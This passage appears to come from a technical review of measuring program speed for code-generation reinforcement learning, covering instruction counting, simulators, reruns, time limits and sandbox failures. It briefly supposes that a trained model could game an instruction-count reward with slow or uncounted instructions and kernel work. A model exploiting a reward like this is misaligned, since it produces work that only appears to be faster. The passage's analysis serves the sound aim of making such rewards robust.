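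All three versions trained for speed stayed ahead of the baseline, although their scores were too close to rank them reliably against each other. The size of the advantage varied with the offset. The best version led ordinary training by 19 percentage points with the highest offset, a relative gain of 49%, and by 3 points with the lowest, a relative gain of 250%.

Calibration had much less effect during training than during scoring. The team trained 16 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with eight corrections and two ranking rewards. The versions trained with the top-30% reward had p10 scores between 39.3% and 41.9% when scored with the same correction. Changing the scoring correction lowered a similar model's score from 41.1% to 5.8%. GRPO may explain some of the similarity in scores across training corrections, because it compares programs within a group, which partly cancels a correction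 that makes them all look faster.

But the training corrections also differed less at typical running times. Across their range, the multiplier rose while the offset fell, so the changes partly cancelled out. A stored time of 100 milliseconds, about the median for the speed tests, became between 114 and 121 milliseconds. Across the scoring corrections, the multiplier and offset both fell, so the corrected value for the same stored time dropped from 120 to 99 milliseconds, a change three times as large. The experiment shows that training tolerates small calibration errors, but it doesn't test errors as large as those that changed the scores.

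## Counting instructions instead of seconds

A program's running time changes with the machine and its load, but the number of machine instructions it executes hardly changes. A loop that adds up a million numbers performs the same additions on a fast core, a slow core or a shared one. The Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, has relied on this since the 2011/12 school year, when it replaced time limits with instruction limits.

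### How a counter limits a program

Most modern processors have hardware performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions, clock cycles and cache misses. On Linux, software can read them through a kernel interface called perf, which can keep a separate total for each process.

The Olympiad's current sandbox, sio2jail, uses the instruction counter. *SIO2Jail* (Wachulec, Dudkiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes how a supervising process creates a child process and makes it wait while the supervisor attaches a counter. The counter includes only user-level instructions (the program's own, not the kernel's) and starts when the child loads the contestant's program. Once the counter is attached, the child may continue. When the count passes a set threshold, the kernel notifies the supervisor, which reads the counter and kills the program if it is over the limit. If the program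 ends by itself, the supervisor reads the final total.

Contestants still see a time in seconds. If a program executes $N$ instructions and the judge assumes a rate of $R$ instructions per second, the nominal time is

$$T_{\text{nominal}} = \frac{N}{R} .$$

The developers set the rate with a reference program that ran for exactly 1 second on a reference machine. At 4 billion instructions per second, a 2-second limit allows 8 billion instructions. A program that executes 7.2 billion gets a time of 1.8 seconds, even if a busy machine took 3 seconds to run it.

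That rate comes from the master's thesis that proposed the method, *Wykorzystanie sprzętowych liczników zdarzeń do oceny wydajności algorytmów* ("Using hardware event counters to evaluate the performance of algorithms"; Acedański, 2009). The Olympiad's first tool, oitimetool, counted instructions in software instead. It used Pin, an Intel library that inserts counting code into a program while the program runs. A simple test loop took 0.6 seconds normally, 2.7 seconds when Pin counted every instruction separately, and 0.8 seconds when Pin counted whole blocks at once. Wachulec and colleagues found that judging with sio2jail was about five times as fast as with oitimetool.

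### Why judges can run programs in parallel

Another program on the same machine can take turns on the same core, fill the shared cache or lower the clock frequency, but none of this changes which instructions the measured program executes. A judge that counts instructions can therefore use all its cores at once and mix old, new and virtual machines. Dietrich and Kostka add that problem setters can choose limits on their own computers, contestants can reproduce the official times at home, and old limits stay valid when the organisers replace their machines. In training, counting instructions would also remove the need to convert times between machines, and a burst of load that slowed every program by 20% would leave the counts almost unchanged.

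Instruction counts are comparable between machines only if the machines use the same compiler and libraries. When Acedański regraded contest submissions with a slightly newer version of the same compiler, nearly a hundred programs for one task gained about 10 points out of 100. Those programs were graded on running time, but a compiler that produces different instructions changes the count as well.

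### The Polish Olympiad's experience

Before the Olympiad changed its rules, Acedański regraded the programs that contestants had submitted to its first stage in autumn 2008. There were 4,170 programs for five tasks, not including a few in Java. He graded them once on the official machine, which had a Celeron processor, once on a machine with a Xeon processor, and once by instruction count. Each time he set the limits again according to the problem setters' guidelines.

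| What changed | Correlation of total scores | Lowest correlation on any one task |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | 0.9996 | 0.988 |
| Celeron to Xeon | 0.9990 | 0.977 |
| Celeron to instruction counts | 0.9981 | 0.970 |

Dietrich and Kostka cite these correlations as above 0.998, which is true of the total scores but not of single tasks. Counting instructions also changed scores somewhat more than moving to the Xeon processor did. Ten contestants' totals changed by more than 35 points out of 500, compared with three after the move.

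A correlation between scores is also weak evidence that individual verdicts agree, because each task's score combines many tests, and many programs get nearly all or nearly none of the points under any method. In training with an all-or-nothing reward, one changed verdict could take away a program's entire reward.

Some of the changes were improvements. On one task, six programs with nearly full marks lost 30 to 60 points under instruction counting. All six used slower algorithms than the setters wanted to reward. They had passed because the limits were based on the running time of the setters' own solution, which used the cache so badly that the limits were very loose. Counting ignored the cache misses, which allowed tighter limits. But on another task, counting raised several programs with inefficient algorithms from about 40 points to between 80 and 90.

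The Olympiad first used the method officially in its 2011 final, which had fewer than 100 contestants. It judged every submission by both running time and instruction count and kept the better score, so the new method couldn't lower anyone's result. In 2011/12 it used oitimetool alone in all three stages.

Wachulec and colleagues later compared sio2jail with oitimetool on about 500,000 runs of old submissions. The two counts were almost identical in the great majority of cases. They differed mainly on a type of instruction that repeats itself, for instance to copy a block of memory, because Pin counts every repetition while the hardware counts all the repetitions as one instruction. The team found that this mattered for few submissions, and sio2jail came into use in 2018.

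Two other Polish contests, the collegiate championship and the open contest Algorithmic Engagements, decided against instruction counting. Dietrich and Kostka explain that their contestants and problem setters already had enough experience with real time, so the organisers expected little benefit.

### How repeatable the counts are

Dietrich and Kostka describe the measurement as deterministic, meaning that the same program with the same input always gets the same count. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, show that this is not strictly true. They wrote a test program whose exact instruction count they knew, about 227 million, and ran it ten times on each of a range of Intel and AMD processors.

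On nearly all of them, the instruction counter added one extra instruction for every hardware interrupt, most often an interrupt from the periodic timer. The first use of a page of memory also added one. The likely cause is that the processor counts part of the kernel's return from an interrupt as a user-level instruction. A program that runs for longer receives more timer interrupts, so even the instruction count depends slightly on speed.

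The effect is tiny: if the timer interrupts a program 1,000 times a second, a 2-second run gains 2,000 instructions, or 0.000025% of 8 billion. Weaver and colleagues also ran standard benchmark programs repeatedly on one processor. After they corrected for known errors, the totals varied by at most about 700 instructions, although most totals were in the tens or hundreds of billions. Variation this small would practically never push the 1.8-second program from the earlier examples over a 2-second limit.

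Errors that repeat on every run can be larger. Some processors count certain instructions twice, and on one older Intel model this raised the totals of some benchmarks by up to 2%. On the processor used for the benchmark runs, the hardware totals differed from Pin's by up to 0.6%. Such errors don't make results vary between runs on one machine, but if a team sets a limit on one type of processor and applies it on another, a program within a percent or so of the limit could get different verdicts on the two.

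Reading the counter also adds instructions to the count. Zaparanuks, Jovic and Hauswirth (2008), in *Accuracy of Performance Counter Measurements*, measured empty code and got counts from almost zero to more than 2,500 user-level instructions, depending on the software that read the counter. This error is negligible for a judge with a limit of billions of instructions, though it matters when measuring a short function.

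Stopping a program at an exact instruction is also hard, because the interrupt signalling that the count has reached the threshold arrives slightly late. A judge can let the program run slightly past the limit and then compare its instruction count with the limit.

The program itself may be the largest source of variation. If it seeds a random number generator from the clock, or keeps improving its answer until a certain time, it executes different instructions on each run. Wachulec and colleagues excluded such programs from their comparison.

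### What a count leaves out

An instruction that waits for main memory counts the same as one whose data is already in the cache. Acedański showed this with programs that fill a table of 100 million bytes.

| Table and order | Core 2 Duo | Xeon | Celeron | Nominal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 10,000, row by row | 0.05 s | 0.11 s | 0.08 s | 0.13 s |
| 10,000 × 10,000, column by column | 0.81 s | 0.97 s | 11.98 s | 0.13 s |
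| 1,000,000 × 100, column by column | 3.85 s | 3.76 s | 5.56 s | 0.13 s |

Neighbouring entries in a row are next to each other in memory, so the processor fetches many at once. Going down a column requires a jump to a distant address each time. On the Celeron, filling the square table by column was about 150 times slower than by row, but the instruction count hardly changed. Acedański compares the nominal processor to one with an unlimited cache.

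A model trained on instruction counts would gain nothing from arranging a program's data well, although that can matter more to real speed than removing a few instructions. This is a more serious flaw in a speed reward than in an ordinary time limit, where it may be acceptable or even desirable because contest limits mainly exist to reject poor algorithms.

Instructions also take different amounts of time when memory isn't involved. A division usually takes much longer than an addition, but each counts as one. Marine7, a Codeforces user, asked whether contestants at the Polish Olympiad could exploit this by writing programs with fewer but slower instructions. One reply suggested flushing output often and allocating memory in many small pieces. Much of that work happens in the kernel, where sio2jail doesn't count instructions. Nobody in the discussion reported gaining points this way, and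 a contestant has little reason to try when a better algorithm saves far more. Reinforcement learning with a speed reward has more opportunity to find such tricks, because it compares many programs for the same problem and reinforces whatever lowers the count.

A program could use the self-repeating copy instruction to copy a megabyte, and a hardware counter would count the copying itself as only one instruction.

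#### The clock as a backup

A sleeping program executes no instructions, so it would never reach an instruction limit. Sio2jail therefore also limits real time and CPU time. These limits have to be loose because a program with a low instruction count can still take a long time. On the Celeron, the column-by-column program took 12 seconds of real time for 0.13 nominal seconds. A tight limit would time out programs like this one and make their verdicts depend on load again. The drawback of a loose limit is that a sleeping program can occupy its sandbox for longer.

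### Python, Java and threads

The Polish results come mainly from C++, which a compiler turns into machine instructions before the program starts. A Python program runs inside an interpreter, which may execute dozens of machine instructions for one simple step. The counter includes all of these and the instructions that start the interpreter, so upgrading Python can change every count. By default, Python also varies the internal order of sets of strings between runs, which can change the count slightly. A team can prevent this by fixing the seed that Python uses to randomise the order.

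Numerical libraries complicate comparisons between Python programs. NumPy may process several numbers with each instruction, while an ordinary Python loop needs many instructions for each number. The NumPy version is usually much faster, but the ratio of the instruction counts may differ from the ratio of the running times.

In some languages, the instruction count can still depend on timing, though probably less than the running time does. Java and some versions of Python use just-in-time compilation, which translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs. The compiler often works in a separate thread, and if a busy machine delays it, the program spends longer in the slow, interpreted version of its code and executes more instructions. Garbage collection, which finds and frees unused memory, can also run in separate threads and at different moments in each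 run.

Programs with several threads have a similar problem. A thread that waits by repeatedly checking a value executes more instructions the longer it waits. The 2018 version of sio2jail avoided this by counting only the main thread and blocking the system calls that create others. Wachulec and colleagues left support for threads and Java to future work. Perf can add up the counts for a whole control group, which would stop a program from hiding work in another thread, but the total would still vary with how long threads wait.

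#### Machines without counters

Sio2jail's developers wrote that the instruction counter works in most virtual machines. But the host has to make it available, and cloud providers may not. Container software may also block the system call that opens the counter. With gVisor, a count taken from outside the sandbox could include instructions from gVisor's own kernel as well as the program's.

A training team that rents its machines should check that the hardware instruction counter is available before designing a reward around it. Software such as Pin can count instructions without hardware support, but it slows every program down.

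### Simulated processors

A simulator can include the time taken by cache misses and slow instructions and still give the same result every time. The best-known use of a simulator for generated code is in PIE, the dataset of C++ edits from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023).

The team first tested ordinary timing by running Hyperfine, a precise timing tool, on 500 pairs of identical programs. The average "speedup" was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Some of the excess over 1 comes from averaging ratios. If a delay doubles one of the two times, the ratio is either 2 or 0.5, which average 1.25 rather than 1. But anyone who didn't know the programs were identical would have taken the most extreme pairs for successful optimisations.

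Shypula and colleagues switched to gem5, which simulates a processor in detail, and configured it to resemble Intel's Skylake design. They ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label the dataset. However, they stopped simulations after two minutes of real time and noted that this could cause slight variation.

The main drawback of simulation is that it is slow. Acedański's 0.6-second loop took 33.7 seconds in Bochs, an emulator that carries out each instruction in software, and modelling the cache too would take longer. *ECO* (2025), a later study of code optimisation, also used gem5 and removed redundant examples from its data partly because the simulations required so much computation. The simulated times also apply to only one model of processor, so a program that runs faster in gem5 may not run faster on a machine with a different cache.

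*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also uses gem5, to compute its speedup reward during training. The simulation stops if a rewrite uses more than three times the original program's simulated time, and the rewrite gets no reward. This works like a time limit, but the load on the machine doesn't affect which rewrites exceed it.

### Instruction counts in benchmarks and rewards

*COFFE* (2025), a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, uses instruction counts to choose its tests. Its developers generated 20 demanding tests per problem and measured each one 12 times, with a limit of five seconds per measurement. They dropped each test's highest and lowest counts, averaged the rest, and kept the five tests with the highest averages. The repeated measurements suggest that they didn't expect a single count to be exact. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026)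 still uses the benchmark.

At least one team has used instruction counts as a training reward. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family this way. They chose counts over wall-clock time to avoid variation from the operating system. For a correct program that executes $N_i$ instructions, let $C_i = -\log N_i$, so that faster programs have higher values. The reward is

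$$R_i = 1 + (C_i - C_{\min})\,\frac{\min(1,\; C_{\max} - C_{\min})}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}},$$

where $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$ belong to the slowest and fastest correct programs for the same problem. The slowest correct program earns 1, and the fastest earns at most 2. A program that fails a test earns 0.

Suppose three correct programs execute 1, 1.5 and 2 billion instructions. With natural logarithms, their rewards are 1.69, 1.29 and 1. If another processor counted 1% more instructions for each program, the rewards would stay the same, because the logarithm turns the common factor into a common offset, which cancels.

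Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The speed scores in the table come from the EvalPerf and Mercury benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Training | EvalPerf: speed | EvalPerf: correct | Mercury: speed | Mercury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5% | 74.8 | 77.2% |
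| GRPO | 84.0 | 81.4% | 79.2 | 87.5% |
| RLOO | 82.0 | 82.5% | 76.0 | 89.9% |

GRPO produced faster programs and RLOO more correct ones, with gaps of one to three points. The team suspects that GRPO's normalisation magnifies errors in the speed reward as well as small improvements. Counting instructions doesn't fully prevent this, because identical programs can still differ by a thousand instructions in a billion, and the normalisation can magnify even that difference.

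Tests with larger inputs also seemed to help. With GRPO, they raised the Mercury speed score from 76.9 to 79.2 but lowered correctness from 90.7% to 87.5%. However, the paper's scores without these tests are identical for two different starting models, so one set may be a copying error.

The best results came from training the model for correctness first and then for speed with RLOO. Averaged over the two benchmarks, correctness rose from 77.4% to 87.6% and the speed score from 76.2 to 83.9. The experiment shows that a model can learn from instruction counts, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding timing noise, because Feng and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical model using measured seconds.

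## Isolated machines, reruns and looser limits

Most training systems time programs in seconds rather than count instructions, so they have to limit timing noise or make verdicts less sensitive to it. The easiest way to limit the noise is often to cap how many programs run at once.

If 1,024 programs that each need 1 second of computing start together on a machine with 32 cores, each takes about 32 seconds of wall-clock time and misses a 2-second limit. If the machine runs 32 at a time and queues the rest, each takes about 1 second once it starts and meets the limit, provided that its timer starts when it leaves the queue. The last program still finishes after about 32 seconds, so the cap doesn't reduce throughput in this example. Memory may require a lower cap. If each program can use 1 GB and the machine has 24 GB to spare, it can safely run at most 24 at once.

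### Reserved cores and separate machines

Reserving whole cores and fixing their frequency reduces throughput. In the earlier example, two programs sharing a physical core got 1.3 times as much done as one program alone, and reserving the core gives up that gain. The test program in Yandex's experiment seems to have run about 25% slower at a fixed frequency. If both figures held for a whole workload, it would need about 60% more machines.

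These settings can't make a slow machine match a fast one. Tykvin says Yandex therefore used the same hardware for all its judging machines, and planned to divide any mixed hardware into uniform pools and hold each contest within one pool. A training team could send all the rollouts for a problem to one pool, so that differences between pools don't affect comparisons between those rollouts.

Moving the programs off the training machines also protects the training run. Seven of the local training runs by Chambon and colleagues ran out of memory. Communication between the training machines also failed in those runs, and each used 12 to 32 hours before it stopped for good. On the remote service, a program that exceeds its 1 GB memory limit can fail without taking memory from the model.

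#### How repeatable the remote times were

In the calibration runs on the remote service, the standard deviation between repeated runs averaged 12.4 milliseconds and 9.1% of the running time. It was between 6.2 and 26.7 milliseconds for the middle 90% of program-test pairs. This variation made up only about 0.9% of the total variance in the data, and nearly all the rest came from real differences between programs and tests.

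The standard deviation of a program's average rank among human solutions was 2.1 percentage points across these runs, compared with 3 points when the team compared ranking formulas and 11 points in the local sandbox.

The remote figures may look slightly better than they should because the team left out six of 660 runs that were too unstable to use without the local sandbox. The local figure also comes from a different set of problems, and the comparison can't separate the effect of isolation from differences in hardware and timers. Isolation did not reduce the slow drift that made recalibration necessary.

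#### The cost in machines

The training problems in DMC-Optim have about 345 tests each, counting the original tests and both kinds of added ones. A human solution takes about 65 seconds to run them all. A training step uses roughly three problems with 16 rollouts each, and a run of 10,000 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model takes a little over a day. If the model's programs ran every test and took as long as the human solutions, they would keep around 300 cores busy throughout the run. The number of cores needed could be higher, because the system also runs programs for groups that it later discards for having equal rewards, and because a service needs spare cores for peaks in demand.

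Three hundred cores would fill about five of the 64-core machines on which Zheng and colleagues tested ScaleBox. But throughput may not grow in proportion to the number of machines. In their test, adding a second machine raised it by 28%, and adding a third raised it by another 24%.

Chambon and colleagues' extra calls to the remote service for speed tests made generating and scoring rollouts take about 15% longer. This slowdown was small compared with that from running the tests locally.

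### Running a timed-out program again

A program that timed out because of a random delay will often pass on the next run. Suppose a correct program falsely times out in 8% of runs, like the earlier one that needs 1.8 seconds under a 2-second limit. If the runs are independent and one pass is enough, allowing three runs lowers its false timeout rate to $0.08^3$, or about 0.05%.

The same rule gives programs that are too slow more chances to pass. A program that needs about 2.25 seconds passes 8% of single runs, but it passes at least one of three runs $1 - 0.92^3$, or 22%, of the time. The table compares several rules for these two programs, with one test and 8% noise.

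| Rule | Sound program times out | Slow program passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 8% | 8% |
| Any pass in two runs | 0.6% | 15% |
| Any pass in three runs | 0.05% | 22% |
| Majority of three runs | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| One run, limit raised by 10% | 0.3% | 39% |
| One run, limit doubled | 0% | 100% |

A majority vote reduces both errors, but every program needs at least two runs. Accepting any pass takes less compute, because only programs that time out run again. It is also better suited to training than to contests. The program that needs 2.25 seconds prints the right output and may well use the intended algorithm, so occasionally rewarding it in training probably does little harm. In a contest, it could pass while another contestant's equally slow program failed.

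Even one rerun could greatly reduce the number of groups that contain a false timeout. In the earlier example, each correct program had a 1% chance of a false timeout, so 15% of groups of 16 correct programs were affected. An independent second run after each timeout would reduce that to about 0.2%.

#### What to run again

Rerunning only the test that timed out works better than rerunning the whole program. The 1.8-second program has a 58% chance of a false timeout if it needs that long on each of ten tests. Allowing up to three runs of the whole program lowers this only to 19%, because each run must finish all ten tests within the limit. Allowing up to three runs of each test lowers it to about 0.6%. A program that is too slow on several tests still rarely passes, because each of those tests must happen to finish within the limit at least once. If it needs 2.25 seconds on three tests, it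 passes about 1% of the time with up to three runs per test.

Most of the time spent on reruns goes to programs that will never pass. A program in an endless loop runs until the limit every time, so three runs take three times as long. With a 2-second limit, a sandbox can instead let programs run to, say, 2.5 seconds and repeat only the tests that finish between 2 and 2.5. This would miss programs held up by a long stall, but many of them can be caught by also repeating tests that used much less CPU time than wall-clock time. Programs that sleep show the same gap, so the number of reruns still needs a cap.

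#### Why reruns are not independent

The 0.05% figure assumes that the runs are independent, but an immediate rerun on the same machine may run under the same load. If the machine is busy 10% of the time, and the sound program times out in 80% of runs during busy periods and never otherwise, a single run still has an 8% chance of a false timeout. But if all three runs fall in the same period, they all fail $0.1 \times 0.8^3$, or 5.1%, of the time, about a hundred times as often as with independent runs.

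Sending the rerun to another machine helps when the first machine is the problem, but not when the whole service is slow. Reruns can then worsen the slowdown by adding load. If 40% of runs time out during a burst and each program can have up to two reruns, the machines have to handle 56% more runs when they are already slow.

Waiting for the burst to end also has drawbacks. Chambon and colleagues keep the time for retries short because the model keeps changing while a rollout waits for its result. If the service speeds up or slows down in the meantime, the delayed rollout's running times also become less comparable with those of the rest of its group. Their system retries only when the service returns no usable result and treats an ordinary timeout as final, so their training runs provide no evidence on how well rerunning timeouts works.

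Contest organisers have also considered such reruns, and Tykvin describes two plans for Yandex. One was to run submissions on cloud machines first, then use physical hardware to recheck any that exceeded the time limit. This would correct false timeouts but not false acceptances, because a program that passed in the cloud would not run again. The other was to run each submission on several machines in parallel and recheck it if the results differed. This could catch both kinds of error but would multiply the number of runs.

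### Raising the limit

A higher time limit works even when delays are shared or recur on every run. For many problems, it hardly weakens the test of the algorithm. Sorting 200,000 numbers takes on the order of $n \log_2 n$ steps, about 3.5 million, while comparing every pair takes $n^2$, or 40 billion. If the sorting program takes 0.5 seconds and each step takes the same time in both programs, the pairwise program takes about an hour and a half, so it fails whether the limit is 2 seconds or 4. Even if a library such as NumPy made each of its steps 100 times faster, it would need almost a minute.

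The choice of limit matters when the unwanted algorithm is only a few times slower. With an intended time of 0.5 seconds, a 2-second limit accepts programs up to four times slower, and a 4-second limit accepts those up to eight times slower. An algorithm that takes 2.5 seconds, five times the intended time, fails the first limit and passes the second. An algorithm with an extra factor of $\log_2 n$ would in theory be almost 18 times slower at this input size, but it may be only five times slower if its steps are simpler.

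Raising a limit also creates new borderline solutions. With a 4-second limit, a program that needs 3.6 seconds is as exposed to 8% noise as the 1.8-second program was under the old limit. The total number of false timeouts falls only if fewer programs lie near the new limit. This seems to be true for LiveCodeBench, where raising the limit from 5 to 10 seconds increased the share of passing programs only slightly, from 43.6% to 44.2%. It may not be true for problems with larger tests or for slower languages.

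Verdicts seldom change when tests finish far below the limit. Chambon and colleagues reran human solutions that had already passed the original tests, most of which were very short. In a sample of 257 problems, an average of 99.99% passed again. They then added new tests. This should never raise the number of solutions that pass every test, but it did on two of the 257 problems, which the team attributes to timeouts that varied between runs.

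Higher limits let programs that will time out anyway occupy their sandboxes for longer. A program that loops forever on 120 speed tests uses 20 minutes of core time under a 10-second limit, but only 4 minutes under a 2-second limit. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the sandbox can avoid most of this waste by stopping at the first timeout. But if the tests run in parallel, many may already have started by then.

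### Dropping tests or problems

Even good solutions run close to the time limit on some tests. A team can remove those tests and keep the same limit for the others. But the largest tests are also the ones that reject slow algorithms. If a team removed all the maximum-size tests for the pairs problem, the program that compares every pair might pass.

Chambon and colleagues remove an added correctness test if more than 20% of the known-correct solutions time out on it. They start with the worst tests and remove at most a quarter of a problem's added tests for this reason. For speed tests, the threshold is 90%, because a test can still separate fast programs from slow ones when some correct programs time out on it.

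The rule targets only tests that are far too demanding. A correctness test on which 15% of correct solutions time out stays in the dataset, and the solutions that fail it no longer count as known-correct. If a problem loses more than 25% of its correct solutions this way, or has fewer than five left, the team drops the whole problem. This rule and similar ones for crashes and wrong outputs removed 867 of 3,928 problems, or 22%. The team warns that strict filtering can leave mostly easy problems, because the problems where new tests reveal mistakes are often hard.

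Raising the time limit is usually a better first step than dropping a problem, because the model can still learn from the problem. Dropping the problem makes more sense when good and bad algorithms differ so little in speed that no limit separates them reliably.

Repeated runs of known solutions could guide these choices. Chambon and colleagues suggest storing a standard deviation with the running time of each human-written solution and using it to add a safety margin to time limits, avoid tests where the timing differences are mostly noise, and choose which programs to rerun. They haven't tested these ideas.

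### When the service returns no verdict

A remote service adds a new kind of failure, because a request can end without any usable verdict. If a retry on the remote service also fails, the system used by Chambon and colleagues can run the test in the local sandbox, and what happens next depends on the kind of test:

| Test | What the system does if the local run succeeds |
|---|---|
| Correctness test | Counts a pass and ignores the local running time |
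| Speed test | Records a timeout of 10 seconds |

The system can skip the local run if another test has already shown that the program is wrong, because the reward will be −1 anyway. If the only other failures are timeouts, the local run may still be worthwhile, since it could reveal a wrong output.

The rule for correctness tests allows a small risk of false acceptance. A program that finishes in under a second locally would probably also have met the 10-second limit on the remote service. If a timeout were recorded instead, a correct program would lose its whole reward. The team estimates that the share of programs affected in the earlier example, with 150 tests and a 0.1% failure rate, would amount to between 45,000 and 66,000 programs in one full training run.

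The team gives an example of why using local times for speed tests is dangerous. Early in training, a program uses too much memory on a large test, and the service returns a slow time, which lowers the reward. Later the model writes a worse program that uses even more memory, and the service returns nothing. If the local machine has more memory free, it may run this program quickly, and using that time would reward the model for getting worse. Recording 10 seconds instead avoids this, but it penalises some fast programs when the service fails. One such result among 120 speed tests changes a program's average rank by less than a percentage point, but a program can get many of them during a burst of failures.

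#### Discarding affected rollouts

A simpler rule is to discard every rollout with a missing result. With $n$ tests and an independent failure rate $f$ per test, the share lost is

$$1 - (1-f)^n .$$

With 80 tests, this rule discards about 80% of rollouts at a failure rate of 2% and 33% at 0.5%. It also discards a larger share of rollouts on problems with more tests. At 0.5%, a program with 30 tests has a 14% chance of being discarded, and one with 150 tests has a 53% chance.

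These rates are much higher than those the team observed. In its 13 training runs on the remote service, only about 0.1% to 0.2% of rollouts needed the local sandbox on average, so discarding them would normally have removed very little data. The share reached 42% in the worst burst, but discarding the results might then be better than training on them. This rule could work for a service whose failures are rare and clustered, but not for one with a steady failure rate of even half a percent per test.

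Skipping only the missing tests would keep every rollout, but a wrong program could then pass if only a missing test would have caught its mistake. The team also considered pausing training during a bad period or going back to an earlier version of the model afterwards. It did neither, because both waste expensive computing time and the model may learn from many bad rewards before anyone notices the problem.

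### Checks before and during training

The most direct check for false timeouts is to run known solutions many times under the same load as in training. The solutions should include fast programs, to detect long stalls, and programs near the time limit, to detect ordinary variation. If 3,000 independent runs of fast, correct programs produce no timeouts, the false-timeout rate for such programs is probably below 0.1%. Because load comes in bursts, the runs should be spread over hours and across all the machines.

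A program can fail in a new sandbox for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each failing case in an ordinary container first, and investigated gVisor only if the case failed in gVisor alone. A single comparison can mislead when a test fails at random, as the Jekyll test did, so they also repeated runs on their most important datasets. The same approach works for timeouts if both sandboxes run on the same machine, under the same load and with the same timer.

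Running a fixed set of test programs during training can show whether the service has slowed down. With a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds per run, the average of 100 independent runs would be accurate to about 1 millisecond, enough to detect the 15-millisecond change in overhead between the team's two calibrations. If each run takes 0.1 seconds, the 100 runs take 10 seconds of computing, compared with roughly 3,000 seconds for the tests in one training step. Runs made during the same busy period aren't independent, though, so the average would be less accurate than this. Chambon and colleagues consider such programs more useful for detecting a slowdown than for correcting rewards at every step.

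Logs should record each program's running time as well as its verdict, preferably in both wall-clock and CPU time. A growing gap between the two suggests that programs are waiting for cores, and a rise in passes just below the limit may be an early sign of timeouts. Recording which machine ran each test also helps. Tykvin suggests taking a machine out of service if it keeps getting slower. ScaleBox has health checks and automatic recovery to keep its service available, but a machine can pass a basic health check while running programs 20% too slowly.

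To compare trained models, Chambon and colleagues shuffle the tests for all the models and problems together and run them at the same time, along with human solutions, so that a slow period affects all the models about equally. They store the times so they can try other limits later without rerunning the programs.

The logs should record separate counts of timeouts, memory failures, explicit service errors and unreadable results. These counts should cover short windows of training steps, because an average over a whole run can hide a burst. Even the run with the worst burst resolved 97% of its rollouts remotely on average.
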